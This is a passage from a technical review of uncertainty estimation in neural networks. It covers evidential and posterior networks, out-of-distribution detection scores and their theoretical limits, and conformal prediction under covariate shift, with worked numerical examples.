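Some methods try to get the same information from a single pass through one network. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs a distribution over the probability of "yes". Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.05. The wide distribution represents ignorance about the probability, while the narrow one represents near certainty that it is close to 0.5. With more than two classes, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and the sum of its parameters acts as a count of evidence.

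The methods differ in where the evidence count comes from. Prior networks (Malinin and Gales, 2018) train on both familiar and novel inputs and learn to give the novel ones a flat distribution, so they depend on how well the novel training examples represent later inputs. Evidential networks (Sensoy et al., 2018) train on ordinary labelled data, with a penalty that pulls the output towards the flat distribution.

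The Natural Posterior Network takes the count from the density of the training data. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, first turn an input x into a short list of features z. One part of the network predicts an answer χ from z, and another estimates how common such features were in training. The evidence n is proportional to that density. The final prediction is a weighted average with a prior chosen by the designer:

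(n₀χ₀ + nχ) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the prior is χ₀ = 0.5 with weight n₀ = 1, and the network predicts χ = 0.95 with evidence n. The weighted average of the two is 0.95 when n = 99 and 0.54 when n = 0.1. The evidence comes from a density, which must integrate to 1, so raising the evidence at the training data lowers it elsewhere.

Charpentier and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the network and the density, the evidence tends to zero along almost every ray away from the data. Far enough along such a ray, a ReLU network computes a single linear function, so the features move away without limit and leave the region of high density. The model then returns to its prior, whereas the same linearity makes an ordinary classifier certain. The theorem does not rule out high evidence for a novel input near the data whose features resemble familiar ones.

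### Can a loss reward honest uncertainty?

Evidential networks learn their evidence count by minimising a loss on observed answers. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no loss of this kind can do for epistemic uncertainty what proper scores do for ordinary probabilities. Let Q be the learner's actual belief, a distribution over possible values of p, and let R be the distribution it reports. If the loss for outcome y is L(R,y), the learner expects

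E_{p∼Q} [ Σ_y p(y) L(R,y) ] = Σ_y p̄(y) L(R,y)

where p̄ is the average of p under Q. The belief enters only through its average. Take one learner who is sure that a coin is fair, and another who gives equal weight to a 90% and a 10% chance of heads. Both have an average of 0.5, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can make the truth the uniquely best report for each of them.

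With the Brier score, if the loss scores only the average of the reported distribution, every report with an average of 0.5 does equally well. If the loss instead scores each reported probability separately and averages the results, the 90%-or-10% report has an expected loss of 0.82, against 0.5 for the report that the coin is certainly fair, so the learner does best by reporting no epistemic uncertainty. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises proofs of both results for evidential networks in general. Adding a penalty that pulls the report towards the flat distribution prevents the collapse to a single point, but the strength of the penalty, which the engineer sets, then determines the width of the reported distribution.

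Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and requires a prior. Their theorems cover two broad families of losses but, as they acknowledge, not every case. The argument also depends on the loss scoring one outcome at a time. Scoring two tosses of the same coin together would distinguish the two learners, because one assigns two heads a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.41. Joint log scores, like those of Wang-Henderson and colleagues, use this difference, but an ordinary training set has only one label per input.

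Defenders of evidential networks mostly accept the mathematics but make weaker claims for the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, treats it as a heuristic, adds an entropy term, and stops training before the distribution collapses. A critical paper, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), describes the resulting uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. A relative measure could still help choose which cases to send to a person, but a value of 0.3 bits would not mean the same thing for two different models.

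### Rankings that change with the task

An evidential network did very well in one recent comparison. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. The paper treats the share of people choosing each label as that label's true probability. It then calculates a model's regret, which is how much the model's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities.

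In their example with two images, people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and so does the classifier, so its expected log loss is 0.69 but its regret is zero. Everyone calls the second a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its loss and regret are both 0.60. A system should set aside the first image before the second if the goal is to avoid mistakes, but the second before the first if the goal is to find gaps in what the classifier has learned.

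On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by how well they found regret was only weakly correlated with their ranking by how well they detected novel images (0.18 for moderately novel images and 0.04 for very novel ones). Paplhám and colleagues also measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-off between answering often, avoiding mistakes and avoiding regret, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is a random ordering. The evidential network scored 0.06 on CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble 0.26 and dropout about 0.29. On the other nine datasets, the evidential network and the ensemble scored about the same.

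These regret results weaken the case for a single best method. They come from test images of the same kind as the training images, so they don't contradict the ensemble's better results on corrupted images. A good score for detecting novel images is also weak evidence that a method assigns higher uncertainty to its wrong predictions.

### Is the split well defined?

Some critics think the concepts are flawed as well as the methods. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* lists several proposed formulas for epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from each member to the ensemble's mean. Reverse mutual information takes the divergence in the other direction. A third measure, the average divergence over all pairs of members, is the sum of the two. For two members that assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a binary event, the formulas give 0.53, 0.74 and 1.27 bits.

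Mutual information also breaks rules that seem reasonable for a measure of uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. If every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, about half the value for the members at 0.9 and 0.1. The paper also cites evidence that existing estimators do little better than chance when outcomes are noisy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty often do not separate cleanly, but keeps mutual information because it has worked well in practice.

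Accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be correlated when the true quantities are, which weakens the common complaint that correlated estimates capture the same thing. An earlier benchmark found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates, which led to the conclusion that both were capturing the same thing. But Paplhám and colleagues found that the true quantities had a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. Even so, using a method's two estimates together typically came only 3% to 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than using the better one alone.

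Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because it depends on the chosen inputs and the set of rules under consideration. Suppose two species of bird differ only in colour and a classifier sees them in black and white. Within that model, both labels are equally likely and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the engineer switches to a colour camera but has no labelled colour photographs yet, the uncertainty about the same bird becomes epistemic.

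## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Engineers often don't need to divide uncertainty into two kinds, because they only need to know whether an input is too unlike the training data for the system to handle it as usual. A detector decides this using a score s(x), meant to be high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones, and a threshold λ. It accepts x if s(x) is at least λ and flags it otherwise. Most research is on detecting inputs from classes absent from the training data, and most detectors reuse a network already trained as a classifier.

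### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts against the share of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that the area under this curve has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a random familiar input x scores higher than a random novel input x′, with ties counting half:

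AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′))

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures of 75% to 99% that Pearce and colleagues cite for softmax confidence are AUROCs.

A second measure, FPR95, is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. Neither measure depends on how common novel inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. If a detector with an FPR95 of 17% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, it flags 83 of the novel inputs and 495 of the familiar ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct.

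### Scores from a trained classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = maxₖ p(y=k|x)

The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its chosen answer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that is still hard to beat.

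The score can help detect novel inputs even when the confidence is badly wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. The score did much worse on novel inputs close to the training data. A model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on words from blogs, but the AUROC was only 0.61.

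Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so they discard the logits' overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the energy:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

Here fₖ is the logit of class k and T is a temperature, usually 1. The detector's score is −E(x), which is close to the largest logit. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one image a top logit of 12 and nine others of 4, and gives a second image a top logit of 6 and nine others of −2. The gap is 8 for both images, so both get a confidence of 0.997, but their scores are about 12 and 6. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, and scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

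Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy follows the density of the training data. However, the training loss alone does not determine the energy, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing the probabilities or the loss. The energy score also has the problem shown by the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Along a ray on which the largest logit grows without limit, −E(x) grows too, so the detector treats the most remote inputs as the most familiar.

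The energy score often helps. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six sets of novel images, it reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and it fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on pictures of textures.

A third type of score uses the features in a network's last hidden layer. Let z(x) be those features, μ_c their average over the training examples of class c, and Σ their covariance within classes. The Mahalanobis score is

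s(x) = −min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the spread in each direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 4, and 16 if the variance is 0.25.

### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. The engineer collects images from outside the known classes and trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all classes:

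Loss = E_familiar[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), uniform)]

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and α sets the weight of the outliers. The idea resembles noise contrastive priors and the noise-based penalty of Hein and colleagues. Real photographs make better outliers than noise for this purpose. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, training on a large collection of web images reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 8.5%. Their own variant, which trains the network to give outliers a high energy, reduced it to 3.3%.

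How far the benefit extends depends on the outliers used in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In their experiments, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on unfamiliar-looking pictures of the classes the network knew, because a network that learns to be unsure about anything unusual also becomes unsure about inputs it could have classified.

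The standard test of such methods can hide how narrow their benefit is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors that leave the classifier unchanged but fit a scoring rule using sample outliers. Researchers usually test a fitted rule on other images from the same outlier dataset. Lee and Kang also tested it on outlier datasets not used to fit it. The table compares average AUROCs for a linear rule on the network's features with those for a score that needs no outliers.

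| Familiar data | No outliers used | Fitted, same outlier dataset | Fitted, new outlier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted rule did worse than the score that used no outliers. The rule had mostly learned to recognise one particular dataset. This problem did not arise when engineers tuned only one constant on a validation set reserved for tuning.

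### Why a high density does not mean an input is familiar

Another approach is to train a generative model without labels to estimate the density p(x) of the training inputs, then flag inputs with a low density. However, several groups reported in 2018 and 2019 that generative models can give novel images a higher likelihood than images of the kind they were trained on.

A Gaussian distribution in many dimensions shows how this can happen without any error in the model. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 3,072, so samples lie about 55 units away, almost all between 53 and 58. If zero represents mid-grey, the samples look like television static,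 and the densest point is a plain grey image that the distribution will practically never produce.

Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the centre. The volume at distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹, and this growth outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 55.

A second set of images with the same mean and half the standard deviation would look like fainter static. Their squared distance from the centre is about 768, so their log density under the first distribution is about (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 higher than that of images from the first set. A perfect model of the first set would therefore assign almost every image in the second set a much higher density than its own samples.

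One response is to check whether an input is typical, for example whether its distance from the centre is close to 55. This test would catch both the grey image and the faint static. But Li and colleagues object that someone has to choose the property to test. The average of the 3,072 values is almost always close to zero for samples, so a test based on that average would classify the grey image as typical.

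Density also depends on how the data are recorded. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every value in that range has the same density. If we record u = x² instead, the density is 1/(2√u), which is ten times higher at x = 0.1 than at x = 1. The detector would then flag different inputs, even though the underlying data are the same.

The level of detail matters too. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, an accurate model of the breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Every dog then looks much more novel than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

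A better density model can be worse at detecting novel inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian for each class to an ImageNet network's features, then worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance step by step with a generic one. Detection of novel images improved at each step. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It failed badly at recognizing pictures of textures as novel, and it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies although it had never trained on them.

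### Comparing two likelihoods

Bayes' rule suggests what to calculate instead. The odds that x is novel are proportional to a likelihood ratio:

p(x|novel) / p(x|familiar)

Recording x differently changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed using likelihood ratios to detect novel inputs. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a comparison in which the ratio separates familiar from novel data better than density does.

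A one-variable example shows what the ratio adds. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. A density score flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86, even if the model fits the familiar data perfectly. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), so it flags only large values, and its AUROC is 0.92. Li and colleagues use the same two distributions to show that the model that fits the familiar data best can be very different from the one that detects novel data best. A mean of 0 fits the familiar data best, but a density score detects the novel data best when the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, where the model fits the familiar data very poorly.

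Computing the ratio requires assuming a distribution for inputs that nobody has seen, and that assumption is a prior. If the novel inputs centred on −2 instead of 2, the ratio's AUROC would fall to 0.08, far worse than guessing, while the density score's AUROC would stay at 0.86. Outlier exposure has the same weakness because it uses sample outliers in place of p(x|novel).

### Why classifiers miss novel inputs

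Li and colleagues argue that most detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the network's features are unusual. Softmax probability and energy measure how strongly the network favours one of its known labels. None of these is the probability that an input came from a different distribution, so the detectors flag some inputs from the training distribution and miss some from outside it.

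In their clearest example, they trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis score to pick out photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that would do so, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Similarly, if a network has learned only the colour rule, nothing in that rule requires it to represent a white bus differently from a white lorry, so a detector that reads its features would find nothing unusual.

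Li and colleagues ran an oracle experiment to measure how much of the problem lies in the features. For each combination of four ImageNet-trained networks and three sets of novel images, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar features from novel ones, using labelled examples of both, and tested it on held-out images. No real detector has labelled novel examples to learn from. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and they call the remaining gap irreducible error. A classifier more flexible than a linear one might close part of the gap, but a detector that has seen no novel examples is unlikely to find the right rule.

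Irrelevant features mixed in with the useful ones also caused errors. Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose how many principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) to keep. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on the others, so an engineer could not choose them in advance.

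Scores based on confidence had further problems. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier appropriately gives low confidence to any single label. The AUROC for telling these familiar photographs from novel ones was about 0.6. Novel pictures of striped textures, meanwhile, received the same confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

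Larger models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000, FPR95 was 77% for a ResNet-50 and 56% for a much larger vision transformer pretrained on internet data. The oracle still had an error of over 5% with the larger model's features. Training on more varied images gives a network more features, some of which happen to distinguish new classes, but training doesn't select them for that purpose.

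The argument about ensembles and Bayesian methods is more debatable. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but the number of novel things in the world does not. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior would collapse to a single model, leaving no disagreement to use for detecting novel inputs. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer on top of fixed features became worse at detection as its training set grew.

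That experiment applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer only, and did not use an ensemble. In a full network, weights like those on dead pixels keep their prior no matter how much familiar data the network sees, so the collapse is not inevitable. But the remaining uncertainty helps only if the novel input involves those weights. Similarly, ensemble members that had all learned the same features would all call a dog a cat.

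### What familiar data can teach a detector

These failures might only reflect weaknesses in current methods, so theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if one procedure can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, given enough familiar examples. The same guarantee must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

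Learning the best detector of novel inputs from familiar inputs alone is provably impossible in general when the two can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most novel inputs might fall between 0 and 0.1, or most might fall between 0.9 and 1. The best detector flags a different interval in each case, but the training data are the same, so no procedure can be right in both.

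Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result has little practical use. Their other positive results hold only under restrictions on which distributions can occur, and they conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

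Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more favourable results by weakening the guarantee. Uniform learnability requires that some number of examples, fixed in advance, be enough for every allowed distribution. Non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the distribution and requires only that the procedure eventually stop with a good detector. The table gives their main results.

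| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex and has a density | Yes | No |

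The result in the first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, because any finite sample fits infinitely many possible worlds. If the training data contain temperatures of 20.1 and 20.3 degrees, a reading of 20.2 could still be novel unless we assume something about the values between them.

If the gap τ is known, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the examples fill the familiar region. But if that region is a ten-dimensional cube with sides 10τ long, covering it takes at least 3.9 billion examples, and images have far more than ten dimensions.

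Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. Uniform learning is impossible if the possible familiar and novel regions can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every way and probability can be spread over those regions in any way. A detector, like a predictor, therefore has to start from an assumption, such as a minimum gap between the familiar and novel regions. The features of cats and dogs in the three-class network had no such gap.

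### Novel inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect novelty detector would not show which answers are wrong, because a classifier may label a novel input correctly under covariate shift and can mislabel familiar inputs, for example after a concept shift.

The difference affects how a system should respond to a flag. Under the earlier scoring rule of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, suppose a classifier is right on 90% of flagged inputs and 60% of a particular group of unflagged ones. The average score for answering is +0.5 on the flagged inputs and −1 on the unflagged group, so a system that abstained only on flagged inputs would make the wrong choice in both cases.

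Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured the two abilities separately. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these additions. For one of their two network types, the table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from novel ones and for separating right diagnoses from wrong ones.

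| Score | Rulers: novelty | Rulers: errors | Annotations: novelty | Annotations: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis score was much better at finding novel images and somewhat worse at finding errors. Averaging an ensemble's confidence barely changed novelty detection, which reached only 0.50 for rulers and 0.56 for annotations.

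Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the added ruler or annotation out of each image by hand to see how it had affected the diagnosis. Some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was present, so a system can be right about a novel image for a bad reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both types of score, one after the other. In their tests, this left the most trustworthy predictions, but the system also rejected more images.

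### Benchmark results in 2026

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much detection depends on how a classifier was trained. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 classifiers, using eight sets of novel images. The classifiers all had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and were trained on ImageNet, but with different methods.

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are also better at detection, as earlier work had suggested, but only up to the accuracy of the standard model, 76.2%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest logits, which makes familiar and novel inputs overlap more.

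The type of novel image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of training method and detector explained 21%, far more than the training method or the detector did alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before calculating the energy, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between models. Like several other detectors, it did best or nearly best on the standard model, which researchers had probably used to develop it. GRAM, a method from 2020 that uses statistics from many layers, was more consistent.

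The same study shows that novelty and error are easily confused. Maximum softmax probability separated novel images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91 when the classifier got the familiar images right, but only 0.68 when it got them wrong. GRAM's AUROC was 0.90 in both cases, but it was no better than guessing at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

Progress on popular benchmarks looks rapid. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports average results for a ResNet-50 on four common sets of novel images. FPR95 was 64.8% for maximum softmax probability, 57.5% for energy and 21.9% for SCALE. The paper's method reached 17.0% by multiplying an existing score by a number calculated from the activations before the network averages them over the image. The gain over SCALE was marginal when the novel images closely resembled the familiar ones, as CIFAR-100 photographs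 resemble those in CIFAR-10.

A benchmark from September 2026 concentrates on such cases. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's validation set for mistakes and found 655 images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". The images are unusually hard because they had passed human checks when researchers assembled ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 of one strong classifier, EVA02-L, with the best of 21 detectors for each set.

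| Novel images | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked set | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with written labels. A detector using such a model can compare an image with the names of known classes and with a list of other things the image might show. When a language model wrote this list by naming close relatives of each known class, average FPR95 over eight models fell from 77.8% to 58.6%, and the best model reached 51%. That model's FPR95 fell to 6% when the researchers instead supplied the correct names of the novel objects. Its features could therefore distinguish most of the novel images, but only when the list already named what they showed.

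## Guaranteed error rates, and what happens to them when inputs change

Flagging a novel input does not show how far off the system's answer might be, and none of the confidence estimates described so far comes with a guarantee. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, describes Bayesian learning as offering "empirical reliability", because it often works well but nothing proves that it will meet a target. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, has such a proof. It turns a trained model's single predictions into intervals or sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called the coverage. The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

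### How split conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps.

1. Divide the data into two parts and train a model f on the first.
2. Run the model on the second part, the calibration set, and record the size of each error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where α is the miss rate the engineer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
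4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 errors and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose the model predicts bus journey times and its 90th smallest error is 6 minutes. The interval for a predicted journey of 30 minutes is then 24 to 36 minutes. With fewer than nine calibration errors, the position falls beyond the end of the list, so the interval must be unbounded.

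The proof assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true answer exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which means its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties between errors can only raise it.

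This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gets the same coverage with wider intervals, and Huang notes that the sets tend to become uninformative when the model is small and weak. Huang's remedy is to run a small model on the device and pass an input to a larger one unless the two are likely to agree. This makes the small model about as reliable as the large one, so it does not protect against the large model's mistakes.

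Engineers can also change how they measure error. Dividing each error by an estimate σ(x) of the noise at that input gives the interval f(x) ± qσ(x), which is wider where outcomes vary more. In classification, the set can include every label whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold found in the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of error measure, or score, the most important decision in using the method. It affects how informative the sets are, but the coverage guarantee holds for any score.

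### When the new cases differ

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all the cases a system handles. Suppose 80% of bus journeys are easy to predict and the intervals cover 99% of them, while the other 20% are hard and the intervals cover only 54%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90. If roadworks make half of all journeys hard, coverage falls to 76.5%, even though every journey is of a familiar kind.

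Novel inputs can reduce coverage more. If 20% of deployed cases are novel and the intervals always miss them, while the rest keep their 90% coverage, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A stricter target would not restore 90% coverage, because covering every familiar case would still give only 80%.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and set a target of 90% coverage. Average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test cases and 82.2% on a test set in which they had made some kinds of input more common. The intervals had the same typical width in both tests, so the width did not reveal the drop in coverage.

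### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each input

A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage at every individual input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can achieve this for all data distributions. If inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

To see why, suppose a small region of inputs contains one case in a million. A sample of 1,000 cases has about a 0.1% chance of including any case from it. Now suppose two worlds differ only in this region, where outcomes are near 0 in one and near a billion in the other. In 99.9% of samples, the data look the same in both worlds. So a method that must cover the right answer in this region 90% of the time in either world has to give intervals there that usually stretch from 0 to a billion. The same argument works for any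 larger number.

An engineer can get coverage for groups of inputs by calibrating each group separately, for example 90% coverage for day images and 90% for night images. But each group needs its own calibration cases, and a group without any gets an unbounded interval. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly between neighbouring inputs would also avoid the impossibility, but that assumption is a prior.

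### Reweighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani and colleagues restored coverage in their experiment by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the deployed ones. Their method assumes covariate shift and needs the density ratio w(x), which is how common an input is in deployment divided by how common it was in training. For a new input x, calibration error i gets the weight

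pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

The remaining weight, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to an infinite placeholder for the unknown error on the new case. The interval uses the smallest q for which errors up to q make up at least 90% of the total weight.

In the first section's driving example, night scenes rose from 2% of the images in training to half in use, so the density ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25 for a night image and 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 for a day image. Suppose the system estimates the distance to a pedestrian and the calibration set has 99 images, two of them taken at night. For a new night image, the infinite error gets a weight of 25 / (2 × 25 + 97 × 0.51 + 25) = 0.20. The real errors then have only 80% of the weight, so the interval is unbounded. With 990 calibration images in the same proportions, the infinite error gets 2.5% of the weight and the interval is finite.

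If the training data had no night images, the ratio would be infinite. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) gives this as the reason reweighting cannot handle inputs outside the range of the training data. For such inputs, an unbounded interval at least does not understate the uncertainty.

Reweighting also reduces the effective number of calibration cases, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate as (Σw)²/Σw². For the 99 images above, this is about 8. With so few, the actual coverage can be well above or below 90%, depending on which images happen to be in the calibration set.

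In the wing experiment, reweighting with the true ratio raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. In practice, an engineer has to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell deployed inputs from training inputs and using its odds. This needs many deployed inputs but no labels for them. Two such classifiers each gave 91.0% coverage, although the task had only five input variables and one of the classifiers matched the form of the shift exactly. The other, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an input came from the deployed set, which implied an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. The cap keeps the weights finite but assumes that no deployed input is extremely rare in the training data.

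*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the method also requires a deployment distribution that does not depend on the training data. A system that uses its data to choose which protein to test next violates this condition, because different data would have led it to choose different proteins. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues derived valid weights for one round of this feedback.

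### Adjusting after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not need a density ratio. It makes predictions in sequence and changes the permitted miss rate after each one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

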